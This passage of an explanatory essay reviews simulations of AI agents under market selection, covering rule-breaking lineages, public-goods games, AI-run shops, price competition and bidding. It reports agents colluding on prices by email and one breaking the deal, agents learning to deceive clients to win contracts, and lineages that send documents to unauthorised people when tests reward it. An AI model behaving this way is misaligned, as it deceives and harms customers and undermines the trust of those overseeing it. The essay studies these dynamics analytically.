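| 80% | 68% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |

Copies in the fastest-growing lineage succeed 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a copy that always does the task succeeds 80 percent of the time. But a lineage made up entirely of such copies dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct, which on average is the fifth. So even in this simple market, the best behaviour for a copy differs from the best behaviour for its lineage.

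The result holds only if all the copies share a risk. If each copy were judged separately, the lineage would lose about a fifth of its copies every generation but never all of them, so always doing the task would be best. If all the copies are judged together half of the time, the best share of copies doing the task is 88 percent. Real agents probably face both kinds of risk, since a customer can drop a single assistant and a regulator can ban a model, which removes every copy.

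An 80/20 split is a hedge and a poor model of good conduct, because four-fifths of the copies break the rule whenever the environment rewards good conduct. Brennan and colleagues accept that an agent matched to its environment's rewards behaves well only as far as the environment rewards good behaviour. If people never reward sending a document to an unauthorised person, the fastest-growing lineage never sends one. But under a test that scores only completed tasks, the lineage that always sends the document grows fastest, and it then dies out among people who sometimes reward restraint.

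Brennan and colleagues also consider agents that learn from experience how often to take each action. A simple agent of this kind tallies which action was rewarded and divides its own actions in the same proportions. After 100 cases in which people rewarded withholding, it always withholds. If its developer then puts it through a test that rewards only sending, it will send about 9 percent of the time after 10 cases and half of the time after 100. An agent with 200 earlier cases would need 200 to reach half, so longer experience protects it better, but it would still start breaking the rule long before it sent more often than it withheld. An agent that remembers only its last 50 cases would reach half after 25.

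A built-in prohibition can't wear away like this, but it also can't correct itself if the designer got the rule wrong. Brennan and colleagues therefore prefer it mainly where a single violation would be disastrous and the right conduct is clear.

### Agents that bid, set prices and run shops

In the model, the environment's rewards don't depend on what anyone does. When agents compete directly, each one's reward depends on the others.

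*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 512 people whose AI assistants play games with one another. Three models wrote the assistants' strategies, following instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. The simulated people tended to copy set-ups that had earned more. In one game, each player can keep 1 unit or contribute it to a pool, which is doubled and shared equally among all players. If everyone contributes, each gets 2 units. But a contributor gets back only half of her own unit in a group of four, and about 3 percent of it in a group of 64.

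The population ended at 65 percent in groups of four and 4 percent in groups of 64, on a scale from the worst possible total to the best. In a game about harvesting a shared resource, the figures were 91 and 15 percent. Willis and colleagues think small groups did better because some of them consisted entirely of public-spirited players, who did well enough for others to copy them. If half the population is public-spirited, one in 16 random groups of four will consist entirely of such players, but a group of 64 practically never will. The outcome of selection again depends on who meets whom. Willis and colleagues call their analysis "structural rather than predictive" because it shows where imitation leads, not how soon real users would get there.

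In other simulated markets, competition drove agents out of business. In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), five AI-run shops sold the same good for 365 simulated days, and buyers chose the cheapest of the three shops they happened to see. When Gemini 3 Flash ran the shops, they undercut one another until 87 percent went bankrupt, and the survivors then charged more than three times their cost. With GPT 5.4, 67 percent went bankrupt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, none did, and prices settled at about twice the cost. Each figure comes from three runs, or 15 shops, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between models is large.

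More shops failed when buyers could compare all five. At least 65 percent failed with every model, even when all five were told to price above cost. Economists usually expect better-informed buyers to help efficient sellers, but these shops were equally efficient, so competition had no better method to select. It mostly removed shops until the survivors could overcharge.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied two sellers in a market where the cheaper one makes every sale. Most ordinary learning programs eventually bring prices in such a market close to cost. Language-model agents also did this when they saw only a summary of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 periods. But agents that set a price every period and saw the full history of both sellers' prices kept prices well above cost.

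In a related market with differing products, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices the most. Huck and colleagues found the reverse with people, who competed harder when they could see and copy their most successful rivals. The agents' notes were often about avoiding price wars, which is closer to the matching that people learned in the much longer experiment by Friedman and colleagues. The notes may not reveal why an agent chose a price, but they changed with the information it received.

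An agent's results also depend on its rival. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), an agent facing a competitor that always produced the Nash quantity gradually settled on the same quantity, while two agents facing each other reached higher prices. In Bichler and colleagues' market, agents that saw only their own results took more than 70 percent of the profit from slow learning programs by undercutting them. But one fast program that used its rival's prices took 71 percent of the profit from an agent trying to keep prices up. These results give no reason to think that one way of setting up an agent would win everywhere.

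Agents can also agree on prices and then cheat. In a simulated year of running rival vending machines, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 could email one another. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others agreed, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, not Sol, finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

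In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), deception helped agents win contracts across 50 invented scenarios. A client, played by GPT-4o, saw only the agents' bids, while a second copy of GPT-4o compared the bids with the agents' real abilities. After one contest, each agent reflected on the result and rewrote its own instructions. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 percent, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64 to 78 percent, although nobody had suggested that it deceive.

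Ying and colleagues' experiment doesn't test their conclusion that deception is evolutionarily stable, meaning that honest agents could not spread among deceptive ones. It had only one round of revision, and no agents died out or multiplied. Most of the deception was also there from the start, since every model had already said something false in at least 84 percent of its sessions. When the researchers steered Gemini 2.5 Pro towards honesty, it won every contract, though it still made more than five false claims per session on average. The results do show that an agent can learn to win by deceiving a client who, like El and Zou's audience, has no way to check its claims.

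### What a simulated market can show

A simulation can prove that something is possible under stated conditions. Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment showed that selection can change AI agents that have no feedback, memory or knowledge of the rules, which was previously open to doubt. Simulations can also show which conditions matter, as when Willis and colleagues changed only the size of the groups.

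The experiment can't show how common those conditions are. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents never traded with one another, and their buyer never noticed that nine answers in ten were wrong. A real buyer of arithmetic would notice within a day, but a buyer of legal summaries or medical advice might take years, and by then suppliers could have copied the cheapest prompts many times. The experiment is therefore most relevant to work that is hard to check.

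The simulator's rules can also determine who wins. In *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), 20 models bid for stock and resold it. A few made large profits, while most stayed close to break-even. One model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, earned nothing in any of ten runs because it never produced a valid bid. Such a market partly selects for the ability to format bids correctly, which may have little to do with the ability to run a shop.

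Evidence from real companies would be better. A company that uses thousands of agents could keep a set of problems with known answers and test each new version of its prompts on them, whether or not customers check the work. If accuracy fell after token prices rose, and fell more than it would if prompts were rewritten at random, that would be good evidence that the effect occurs outside the laboratory. The test would require measuring quality separately from survival, as Foster and colleagues did with concrete.

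AI agents have begun to run real businesses, but their results so far provide little basis for selection. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up businesses and compete for the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, after spending only $65 per business on advertising. Another model's business, which printed funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. Copying the top-ranked agent after 77 hours would therefore select for spending very little. A longer trial might reverse the ranking, because a new business usually has to spend money before customers find it.
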